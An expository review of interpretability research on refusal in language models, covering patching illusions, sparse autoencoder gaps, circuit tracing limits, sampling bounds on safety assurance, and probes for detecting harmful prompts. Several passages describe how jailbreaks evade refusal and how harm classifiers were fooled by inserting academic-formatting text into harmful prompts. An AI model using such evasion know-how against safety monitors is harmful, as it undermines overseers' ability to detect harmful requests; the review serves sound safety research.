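Even when the value is natural, copying it along one direction can change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion.

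Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate it with an activation of three numbers, where the output is the second number plus the third. Suppose the output is a tendency to refuse:

- The first number differs between harmful and harmless prompts, but later layers ignore it. It is disconnected.
- The second number would affect refusals, but it is 0 on both prompts. It is dormant.
- The third number carries the difference that the model really uses.

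The activation is (2, 0, 1) on the harmful prompt and (0, 0, 0) on the harmless one, so the outputs are 1 and 0. Now patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two numbers. The two activations differ by 2/√2 = √2 along v, so the patch adds

√2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0)

to the harmless activation. Here are the results beside those of simpler patches:

| What the patch copies | New activation | Output |
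|---|---|---|
| First number only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Direction v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Third number only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three numbers | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |

The patch along v leaves the third number, the model's real path, at 0. It takes the difference between the prompts from the disconnected number and writes half of it into the dormant one. A researcher who saw only the output would think the patch had succeeded completely and conclude that v is how the model passes on the harm.

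Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small when it completed the sentence about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction inside an MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Each figure is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, and a negative figure means that the patch strengthened its preference for the right name.

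| What the patch copied | Inside the MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Changing the whole MLP layer doesn't change the name, but changing one direction inside it removes almost half of the model's preference. Most of that effect disappears when the researchers remove the part of the direction that can't affect later layers. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

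### Why the residual stream is less exposed

This MLP layer has many disconnected directions. It computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. At any one token, everything that earlier layers pass to later ones goes through the residual stream, so no signal at that token can bypass a patch there. Makelov and colleagues therefore argue that residual stream patches are less prone to the illusion. Their own residual direction kept most of its effect when they removed the part that the main name-copying heads ignore.

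Most of the refusal directions in earlier sections lie in the residual stream, as do the features that Che and Li audited, so this illusion is less of a worry for them, though still possible. Che and Li add that setting one feature to a natural value can still create an unnatural activation overall, because the rest of the activation comes from a different prompt.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, these effects are facts about how networks spread information over many neurons, and a good method should find them. They also show that the test for the illusion can reject a good direction. In the toy network from the original paper, they took the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as the real path and removed its disconnected part. By their calculation, only 20%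 of its effect remained. (That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. Rescaled to length 1, it would keep its full effect, but so would the illusory direction, so the test still couldn't separate them in a network this small.)

The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that a single component rarely decides the answer, and that three components with effects this large would together reliably change it.

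A model normally uses a path only if the path is active without patching. A dormant path to refusal or compliance can't explain the refusals that the model already produces, but it may still be worth knowing about, since an unusual prompt could conceivably activate it.

### When a part does more than the whole

In the GPT-2 table, the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound removed 140.7% of the preference, while copying the entire residual stream removed 123.6%. This is odd, because the direction is only part of the stream.

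Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching it alone leaves out an opposing effect that normally accompanies it. For example, if patching the whole activation moves the output by 1 and patching one direction moves it by 3, patching the remainder must move it by about −2.

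Training can select such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a task about film reviews, a direction trained with the usual goal of making the new answer as likely as possible moved the answer 2.98 times as far as copying the whole final activation did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the goal, training directions to match the effect of copying the whole activation. This removed most of the excess across fourteen models. A trained direction's large effect is therefore partly due to its training goal.

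They recommend reporting every learned effect beside the effect of copying the full activation at the same location. If copying the full activation has no effect, researchers shouldn't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that location. This check would be useful for the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues trained, because their training also rewarded effects on refusal. But it would miss the misleading direction in the example with three numbers, because that direction and the full activation both give an output of 1.

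### Removing a component or replacing it

Two edits to the same component can also support opposite conclusions. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) grouped similar activations and found some groups that contained only harmful prompts and others that contained only benign ones. The harm component is the part of an activation that lies along the averages of the harmful groups. Rumbelow edited this component at one layer of two chat models as they answered 32 harmful prompts, and had another model judge whether each reply supplied what the prompt asked for.

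| Edit | Compliance, Gemma-2-2B | Compliance, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Remove the harm component | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Replace it with its average benign value | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Remove a benign component or random directions | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The replacement shows that Gemma's refusals depend on the component, at least at this layer. Someone who had only removed it would have concluded that they don't.

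One possible reason is that zero isn't a neutral value. For example, the component might usually be 6 on harmful prompts and −4 on benign ones, and the model might refuse whenever it is above −2. Removing the component would set it to 0, so the model would still refuse, but replacing it with the benign value of −4 would stop the refusal. Other explanations are possible, because the replacement also adds something typical of benign prompts, which may itself encourage compliance. The direct comparison covers only 32 prompts.

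The effect also depended on which layer was edited. At the layers where harmful and benign prompts were most clearly separated, the same replacement raised compliance to only 0.22 in Gemma and 0.16 in Llama. The component had little control over the reply at some layers where its association with harmfulness was nearly perfect. The groups also did not reliably predict refusal. Of the harmful prompts that the unedited models answered, 32 of 34 in Gemma and 75 of 78 in Llama still fell into purely harmful groups.

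The method used to set a feature's value can change the result. For the verb features in Pythia-70M, Che and Li compared two ways of giving the features the same values. One adds the features' directions to the residual stream, and the other searches for a change that makes the SAE compute almost exactly the requested values. The more exact method did worse on installation (0.80 against 0.95) and much worse on rescue (0.56 against 0.88), though slightly better on removal. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's feature values, so a closer match in those values needn't mean a closer match in what the later layers receive.

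A claim that a harm feature causes refusals is therefore incomplete unless the researcher reports which tokens and layers they edited, what value they wrote, how they wrote it and how they measured refusal.

### A causal handle is not a complete bottleneck

A feature that passes all these tests may still not be the only route to a behaviour. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that behaviour suppressed by an SAE intervention can return while the targeted features stay near their assigned values. In the refusal tests, it returned mostly through the reconstruction error.

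They call a feature a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour, and a complete bottleneck only if the behaviour can't return by any other route while the feature stays fixed. The refusal features and directions in earlier sections are known, at most, to be causal handles.

A single well-controlled experiment can show that a feature is a handle. Showing that it is a bottleneck takes far more evidence, because that claim covers every other route through the model, including the part that the SAE leaves unexplained. No number of successful interventions can fully prove it, since one counterexample would disprove it. If a developer holds a harm feature at a safe value and the bad replies stop, the intervention works on the prompts tested. To rely on it as a safeguard, the developer would also need to know that nothing else in the model can produce those replies.

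### Stating the assumptions

Every causal claim in this area depends on assumptions like these, and researchers seldom list them. Lin and Liu's (2026) position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argues that they should. The proposal follows a practice in economics, where authors are expected to state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for their data to support a causal conclusion.

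For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal paths, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant path, and that the measurement captures the intended behaviour. For SAEs, the assumptions include that the features match the model's own units, that each stands for one concept and doesn't break down into simpler ones, and that together they cover everything relevant. Finding a large patching effect doesn't test any of the patching assumptions. In the example with three numbers, the patch along v had the same effect as copying the whole activation, even though it activated a dormant path.

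Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them in part. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found none, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show whether the main text has such a section. The samples also weren't random. The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it examined the main texts, but it relied on one person's judgement.

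They propose that authors:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them;
4. test at least one, or say what result would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Someone reporting that a harm feature causes refusals might then write that the feature stayed within its natural range, that copying the full activation at the same place had at least as large an effect, and that the first word of the reply is a fair measure of refusal. Readers would know which assumptions to challenge. The last one, for instance, fails for some of the neurons that Li and colleagues found, because those neurons mostly control stock phrases.

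Lin and Liu consider the objection that interpretability is closer to engineering than to causal science. They answer that researchers who make no causal claims can describe their results in other terms and skip the requirement. They accept that the required sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

The engineering objection has some merit, because evidence can be useful without proving that the model normally uses a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can still be a good way to control a model even if the explanation of what it does in the model is wrong. A developer who wants fewer harmful replies may care mainly about whether an edit works on new prompts and what else it damages.

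Features that are only partly causal can also help with monitoring. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary and found SAE features for particular names. Removing one weakened the model's preference for that name, but the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly with fifteen removed at once, so the features had causal effects but weren't necessary for correct answers. Munigety used them to monitor for the model's mistakes and estimated large savings in an imagined customer-service system, based on assumed costs and error rates. When the prompts changed, the features fired in much the same way but had much weaker causal effects. A harm feature that behaved like this could still be good enough to flag a request for review, but its activity would be poor evidence of why the model refused.

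## How much of the computation do these tools miss?

A feature can pass every test of whether the model normally uses it and still account for only a small part of what the model does with a harmful request. The rest matters for safety because it could include another way for the model to produce a harmful reply. Cui and colleagues found that suppressed behaviour returned through the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

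### What a reconstruction loses

Researchers can measure what an SAE leaves out by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicts text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) did this for GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Most of the improvement in prediction comes early in training, so the damage to prediction is smaller than the 10% figure suggests, but the later improvement separates a leading model from an ordinary one.

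A more common score is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE explains, and it can be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few enormous values dominate the residual stream. In the middle layers, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that gets this direction right scores well however poorly it does on everything else. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

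share unexplained outside the direction ≈ overall share unexplained / (1 − w)

An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Excluding the main direction multiplies the unexplained share by about 890. Across the models measured, the share unexplained after this correction was between 12% and 33%. The correction is much smaller for some published SAEs, and only about doubles the unexplained share in Gemma Scope 2.

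To fix this, they remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44% where the direction dominates. It lowered the error outside the direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

Some of the loss also comes from how people train SAEs, not from missing concepts. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short final stage of training on the model's predictions made reconstructions much less damaging to the model's performance. Several different adjustments gave similar gains, and combining them added little, so they were probably correcting the same simple error. Results on other tests of SAE quality were mixed, so an SAE can preserve more of a model's performance without having better features.

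All of these figures are averages over ordinary text. Harmful requests are rare in such text, so an SAE could reconstruct them poorly with almost no effect on its score.

### Features that stay off when they should fire

An SAE can reconstruct an activation well and still give a misleading list of active features. Suppose it has a general feature for weapons and a narrower one for explosives. A text about explosives is also about weapons, so both should fire. But the sparsity penalty increases when both are active, and training can reduce it by building the weapons direction into the explosives feature, so that the weapons feature stays inactive on that text.

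If the two directions are at right angles and the text is represented by 2 units of "weapons" and 1 of "explosives", the penalty on the separate features is λ × (2 + 1) = 3λ. A single feature along the combined direction would have a value of √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, so its penalty is only 2.24λ, and the reconstruction is just as good. The weapons feature then stays off on text about explosives, and anyone monitoring it will miss that text.

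In what researchers call absorption, a general feature leaves out cases that have features of their own. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". A related problem is splitting, where several narrow features divide up one concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Features also tended to be less general in larger transcoders. Adding features to reduce the reconstruction error can therefore make it harder to find one feature that covers a whole concept, such as harm.

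A feature may also be missing altogether. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the rhyming poems they examined from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. Similarly, when a harm feature is inactive, the model may not have represented the harm, or the tool may have failed to capture it. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

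Matryoshka SAEs are one response to absorption and splitting. They learn nested sets of features, and the smallest set has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which makes it more likely to keep general concepts. Google DeepMind used this kind of training for Gemma Scope 2. Researchers who trace circuits usually group narrow features into supernodes instead, which probably loses information.

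### A second training run finds different features

SAE training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can find different features. Delisle and Tan report that when Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. If the features were simply there in the model, both runs should have found the same ones.

The other 70% can still be meaningful, because two runs can divide up the same region of activations differently. Delisle and Tan cite later work which found that the regions mostly recur even where individual features don't. But a feature that a paper calls "the" harm feature may not appear in a second run.

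In five models, Delisle and Tan found that the features a model depends on most were less stable than features overall. They ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became without each one. Only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all features.

The dominant direction also explains this. Each training run rebuilds it from a different set of partly aligned features, whose other components cancel out. Removing one of these features stops the rest from cancelling fully and damages the predictions, so the feature looks important. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. An older kind of SAE, which penalises the size of feature values, had little of this problem even when the direction was left in. Across all features, though,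 the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

Gemma-2-2B, which many refusal studies use, did not have this problem. Llama-3.1-8B had a milder form of it, and its unstable features fired almost only at the token that marks the start of a text. Most of the redundant refusal features that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B also fired at that token, which is another reason to suspect that some were artefacts.

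Transcoders vary between runs as well. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted the features that appeared in both runs, and how many of those closely matched a single neuron in the original layer:

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Found in both runs and matching one neuron |
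|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Enlarging the transcoder from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 stable ones. The largest transcoder therefore had barely more stable features than the layer has neurons (20,480, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately).

The features that match neurons also account for nearly all of the transcoder's resemblance to the real layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input, on a scale where 1 means identical. The full transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron-like features alone, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

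A neuron may respond to unrelated things overall, but its strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, which weakens the case against reading neurons directly. Transcoders did better on narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, which single neurons in this model almost never represented cleanly. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses those extra features.

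### Features from a model that has learned nothing

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments by Heap and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs trained on models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models in several settings, even though models with random weights have learned nothing about harm. One likely reason is that the text itself has structure. The word "bomb" produces the same embedding each time it appears, even in an untrained model, so an SAE could learn an interpretable "bomb" feature from the input alone.

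A readable label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. This matters less for studies that change refusals by changing a feature, because an untrained model has no refusals to change. Running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model would show how much of a result comes from the text rather than from what the model learned.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report one such experiment with 128 features. A top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could keep 20 active at once, but only 23.4% when it could keep 50. Allowing more active features usually improves the reconstruction, so a researcher who chooses settings by reconstruction alone could end up with an SAE that recovers fewer of the true features.

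### How closely the substitute follows the model

The equivalent test in circuit tracing is whether a model still picks the same next token after transcoders replace all its MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model did so half the time.

Replacing only one layer causes far less error. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaced part of one layer of Qwen3.5-27B with a transcoder, and the prediction error rose by less than 0.001. But small errors compound across layers. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, and if each replacement independently had a 4% chance of changing the answer, replacing all 17 would leave the answer unchanged about 50% of the time (0.96¹⁷).

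The result also depends on the tokens tested. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the substitute for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues left out every token that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence. Including these easier tokens raises the agreement rate, so the two figures aren't comparable.

For a particular graph, a more useful question is how much of it the error nodes supply. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a newer cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base. Instead of giving every layer the same number of active features, it shares 360 per token among the 36 layers according to need. They scored graphs for 100 prompts in two ways:

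- **Completeness (0.90):** the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes.
- **Replacement (0.62):** the share of the influence on the output that someone can follow all the way back to the prompt through features.

The second score is lower because gaps compound along a path. If each step is 90% complete, about 60% to 65% of the influence remains after four or five steps. The other 38% or so comes from error nodes, which can't be traced back any further.

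Both scores were better than those of the older designs that Zhuo and colleagues tested, but the transcoder still left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. It did worst in the middle layers, leaving more than 40% unexplained in layers 15 to 19 when every layer had the same number of features. Giving more features to the layers that needed them lowered this by less than two percentage points. This gap matters because several studies place important steps in refusal at middle depth. Doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained share by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained share would take about 76 times as many features.

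Error nodes are a bigger problem on unusual prompts, and jailbreaks are often unusual. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and they couldn't find where the refusal came from. The trace of the over-refusal with the spelled-out word also ended in error nodes.

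Even a complete graph could describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same small changes in the original model and in the corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and they became less similar over further layers. Their sizes diverged more than their directions, and larger transcoders did worse on this. Errors like these help explain why Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

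### What frozen attention hides

The original graphs also can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this word to the earlier "Sally", which is true but uninformative because it doesn't show why the model attended to that token.

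Kamath and colleagues answered this question a few months later with their method for breaking attention scores into pairs of features. The heads that carried the name forward attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match against, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced common names for aunts.

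They had to make this change in 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads, but in fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, which resembles how the backup components in refusal behave.

Because the method uses SAEs at every layer of the residual stream instead of transcoders, one feature's influence on another through an MLP layer is no longer linear. The resulting graph may be harder to interpret and more specific to its prompt.

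*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions that drive attention in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, and calculates how much each contributes to an attention score. Its examples cover categories of words and how models keep track of which items belong together. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built a substitute for attention layers as well as MLP layers, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets people generate the team's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its attention becomes sparse. That may make the circuits easier to read, but they belong to the retrained model, not the original.

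### Why a missing refusal is harder to explain

A researcher can trace a refusal backwards from its first word through the features that were active. This is harder when a model complies with a harmful request, because the refusal features may be inactive and therefore missing from the graph. Millions of features are inactive on any one token, and nearly any of them could be the one that would have led the model to refuse.

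Even with the right feature in hand, the question may have several correct answers. Suppose a refusal feature comes on when its inputs add up to more than 1:

| Input to the refusal feature | Direct request | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's turn to reply | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weapons | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Role play | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1.7 | 0.8 |

For the direct request, the weapons feature supplied 65% of the total and the assistant's turn supplied the rest, so these two contributions are a full explanation. The jailbreak has two explanations. The model would have refused if either the weapons feature had been as strong as usual (1.2) or the role-play feature had been absent (1.3).

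This explanation also depends on which prompts are compared. The role-play feature stands out only because the direct request didn't contain any role play. If the comparison were with another role-play prompt that the model had refused, the weak weapons feature might be the only difference. Ameisen and colleagues expect many future studies to need contrasting prompts of this kind. They also suggest looking for features that would become active after a single ablation, which would narrow the search without a second prompt.

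For safety, the cases that matter most are usually those where the model should have refused but didn't. Developers who find a successful jailbreak want to know what failed, but these tools are better at explaining cases where the model responded as it should.

### From examples to a guarantee

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs. A traced refusal shows that a mechanism operates on that prompt, but they can't guarantee that it operates elsewhere. They also doubt that finding no problem would be strong evidence that none exists, because their method could easily have missed one.

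A rough calculation illustrates this. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and has tools that would find such a flaw a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%

The search has lowered the risk, but not by much.

Testing more prompts gives a firmer kind of assurance. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

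p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

| Prompts tested without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The same arithmetic applies whether a "failure" is a harmful reply or a refusal that didn't follow the expected internal route. Tracing a single prompt, such as the advertisement for bleach and ammonia, therefore gives almost no evidence about how the model handles other prompts. Even after 300 tests without a failure, a service that receives millions of harmful requests could still have thousands of failures.

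The bound holds only for independent prompts drawn at random from the kind of prompts the developer cares about. Ten rewordings of each of 30 requests make 300 prompts, but if rewordings of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, they give closer to the evidence of 30 independent prompts. Finding no failures on plain English requests also doesn't establish the failure rate on Welsh requests or in long conversations.

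The bound gives no assurance against someone who is trying to break the model. If the model fails on one prompt in a thousand, a tester who draws 300 at random has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker can instead learn from each reply, concentrate on whatever seems to work, and stop at the first success.

Interpretability is appealing partly because it might avoid the limits of sampling replies. A developer wouldn't need to sample if they could show that a model refuses whenever a certain harm feature is above some value, and that the feature is above that value on every harmful request. But showing the first requires ruling out every other route through the model that could lead it to comply. The second is again a claim about all possible prompts, so testing the feature on examples is subject to the same bound as sampling replies.

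### Which models and settings researchers have studied

Coverage also depends on which models the tools have been built for. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but it has full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate set of weights for each pair of layers it connects, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples its size. Zhuo and colleagues say the resources required kept them from going larger. The detailed refusal graphs are mainly of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from October 2024.

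A model's design matters as well as its size. Shabalin and Piotrowski evaluated transcoders only on dense models, which use all of their MLP neurons on every token. Most leading open models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many smaller MLPs. A transcoder needs several times as many features as the layer has neurons, and mixtures of experts have so many neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on them for now.

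Better tools may also come more slowly from Google DeepMind, one of the main suppliers. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team behind the release has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

Long outputs are also hard to study, because each graph explains only one token. A model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens before it helps or refuses, and an agent may take dozens of actions, any of which could be harmful. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* begins to trace how models with up to 14 billion parameters handle an agent's memory. But the refusal studies in earlier sections mostly use short requests and look at the first words of the reply. None of them follows a harmful task through long written reasoning or a series of tool calls, where a model might detect the harm at one step but no longer register it several steps later.

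## Do interpretable features detect harmful inputs better than simpler classifiers?

An SAE can miss much of a model's computation and still be useful for detecting harmful inputs. A feature only has to be more active on harmful inputs than on harmless ones, and its label could show a developer what activated it. But anyone with labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts can train a classifier directly on the model's activations, and in most comparisons so far this simpler method has worked at least as well.

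### How a linear probe works

The simplest such classifier is a linear probe. It takes the activation x at one layer and token and computes

s = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where w has one learned weight for each number in the activation, b is a learned offset, and p is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Each training prompt has a label y, which is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

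−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

This penalises confident mistakes heavily. On a harmful prompt, the loss is about 0.1 if the probe gives p = 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives p = 0.1.

A prompt has many tokens, so the developer also needs a rule for combining their scores, such as taking the highest score or using only the last token's score. Finally, the developer chooses a threshold and treats every prompt that scores above it as harmful. Developers often choose the threshold to limit false alarms. They run the probe on harmless prompts, find the score that only 1% of them exceed, and then check how many harmful prompts exceed it.

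Researchers often use the AUROC to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Why a few features might do better

A probe has thousands of weights and can learn patterns that don't hold on new data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three kinds of pattern in training data. Noise is specific to the training examples, and more data usually fixes it. True signal holds everywhere. Spurious correlations hold throughout the source of the training data but not elsewhere, so a classifier that relies on them can do well on test data from the same source and then fail on a new jailbreak.

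They expected SAE features to help classifiers avoid spurious correlations. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and each has its own feature, then a classifier restricted to a few features should pick those and have little room for spurious ones. The usual method is k-sparse probing, in which researchers choose k features, for example those whose average values differ most between harmful and harmless prompts, and train a linear probe on them alone. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) had used the same kind of probe to study how many neurons a model uses to represent a concept.

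The argument on the other side is that an SAE discards information. The toy SAE from earlier, with its offsets of −0.5, shows how this could hurt. Take a linear probe that computes s = 10 × (second number) − 2:

| Prompt | Activation | Active SAE features | Probe's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for instructions for a weapon | (3.2, 0.4, −1.5) | weapons 2.7, dog 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Asks about the history of weapons | (3.2, 0, −1.5) | weapons 2.7, dog 1.0 | 0.12 |

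The probe separates the two prompts, but no classifier that sees only the features can, because the SAE dropped the weak trace of "instructions".

### Anthropic's test on bioweapons prompts

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared interpretable features with simpler classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts related to bioweapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an informal update from October 2024. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, and tested them on several other sets.

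Together, three choices made the feature classifiers perform about as well as classifiers using raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. The text used to train the model, the SAE and the classifier had to be consistent in whether it marked the human's and the assistant's turns. Adding extra biology to the SAE's training text also helped, as did taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token.

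On the set called "human", reading only the last token worked better than taking the highest value, and in Claude 3 Sonnet raw activations did slightly better than features. Taking the highest value makes about 100 times as many features available per prompt, which may have let the classifier fit peculiarities of the synthetic data.

Features had their clearest advantage on prompts in unfamiliar formats. On synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded as strings of letters and digits, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. The SAE in this comparison was trained on text that was 90% biology, so the result may not hold for a general-purpose SAE.

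The features also revealed a flaw in the training data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, which happened to appear mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic data. Bricken and colleagues added text that activates this feature to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers then rated almost all of them as harmless. The raw-activation classifier had learned the same bad cue, but the researchers couldn't read this from its weights. When they looked for an attack using the raw activations with the largest weights, they found a much less effective one.

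A classifier trained on the reconstruction error alone performed about as well as one trained on the features or on the raw activations. A harm detector can therefore work without any of the SAE's features, which makes the features' good scores harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty shrinks feature values and leaves part of each feature in the error, as happened to "weapons" in the toy example.

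They concluded that features add significant complexity, and that raw activations are a strong baseline which may be preferable when performance matters most.

### Google DeepMind's test on new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a more demanding test of generalisation, on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent and tested them on prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training:

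| | Training data | New test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often over-refuse, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful prompts | Four | Two others |
| Harmless tasks built around the original text | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or find synonyms |
| Number of prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

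The harmless tasks keep the alarming words but ask for something innocent. A classifier that only detects dangerous vocabulary would fail on them.

The linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, a sparse probe fitted the training data and did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new data, where it was expected to have the advantage. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

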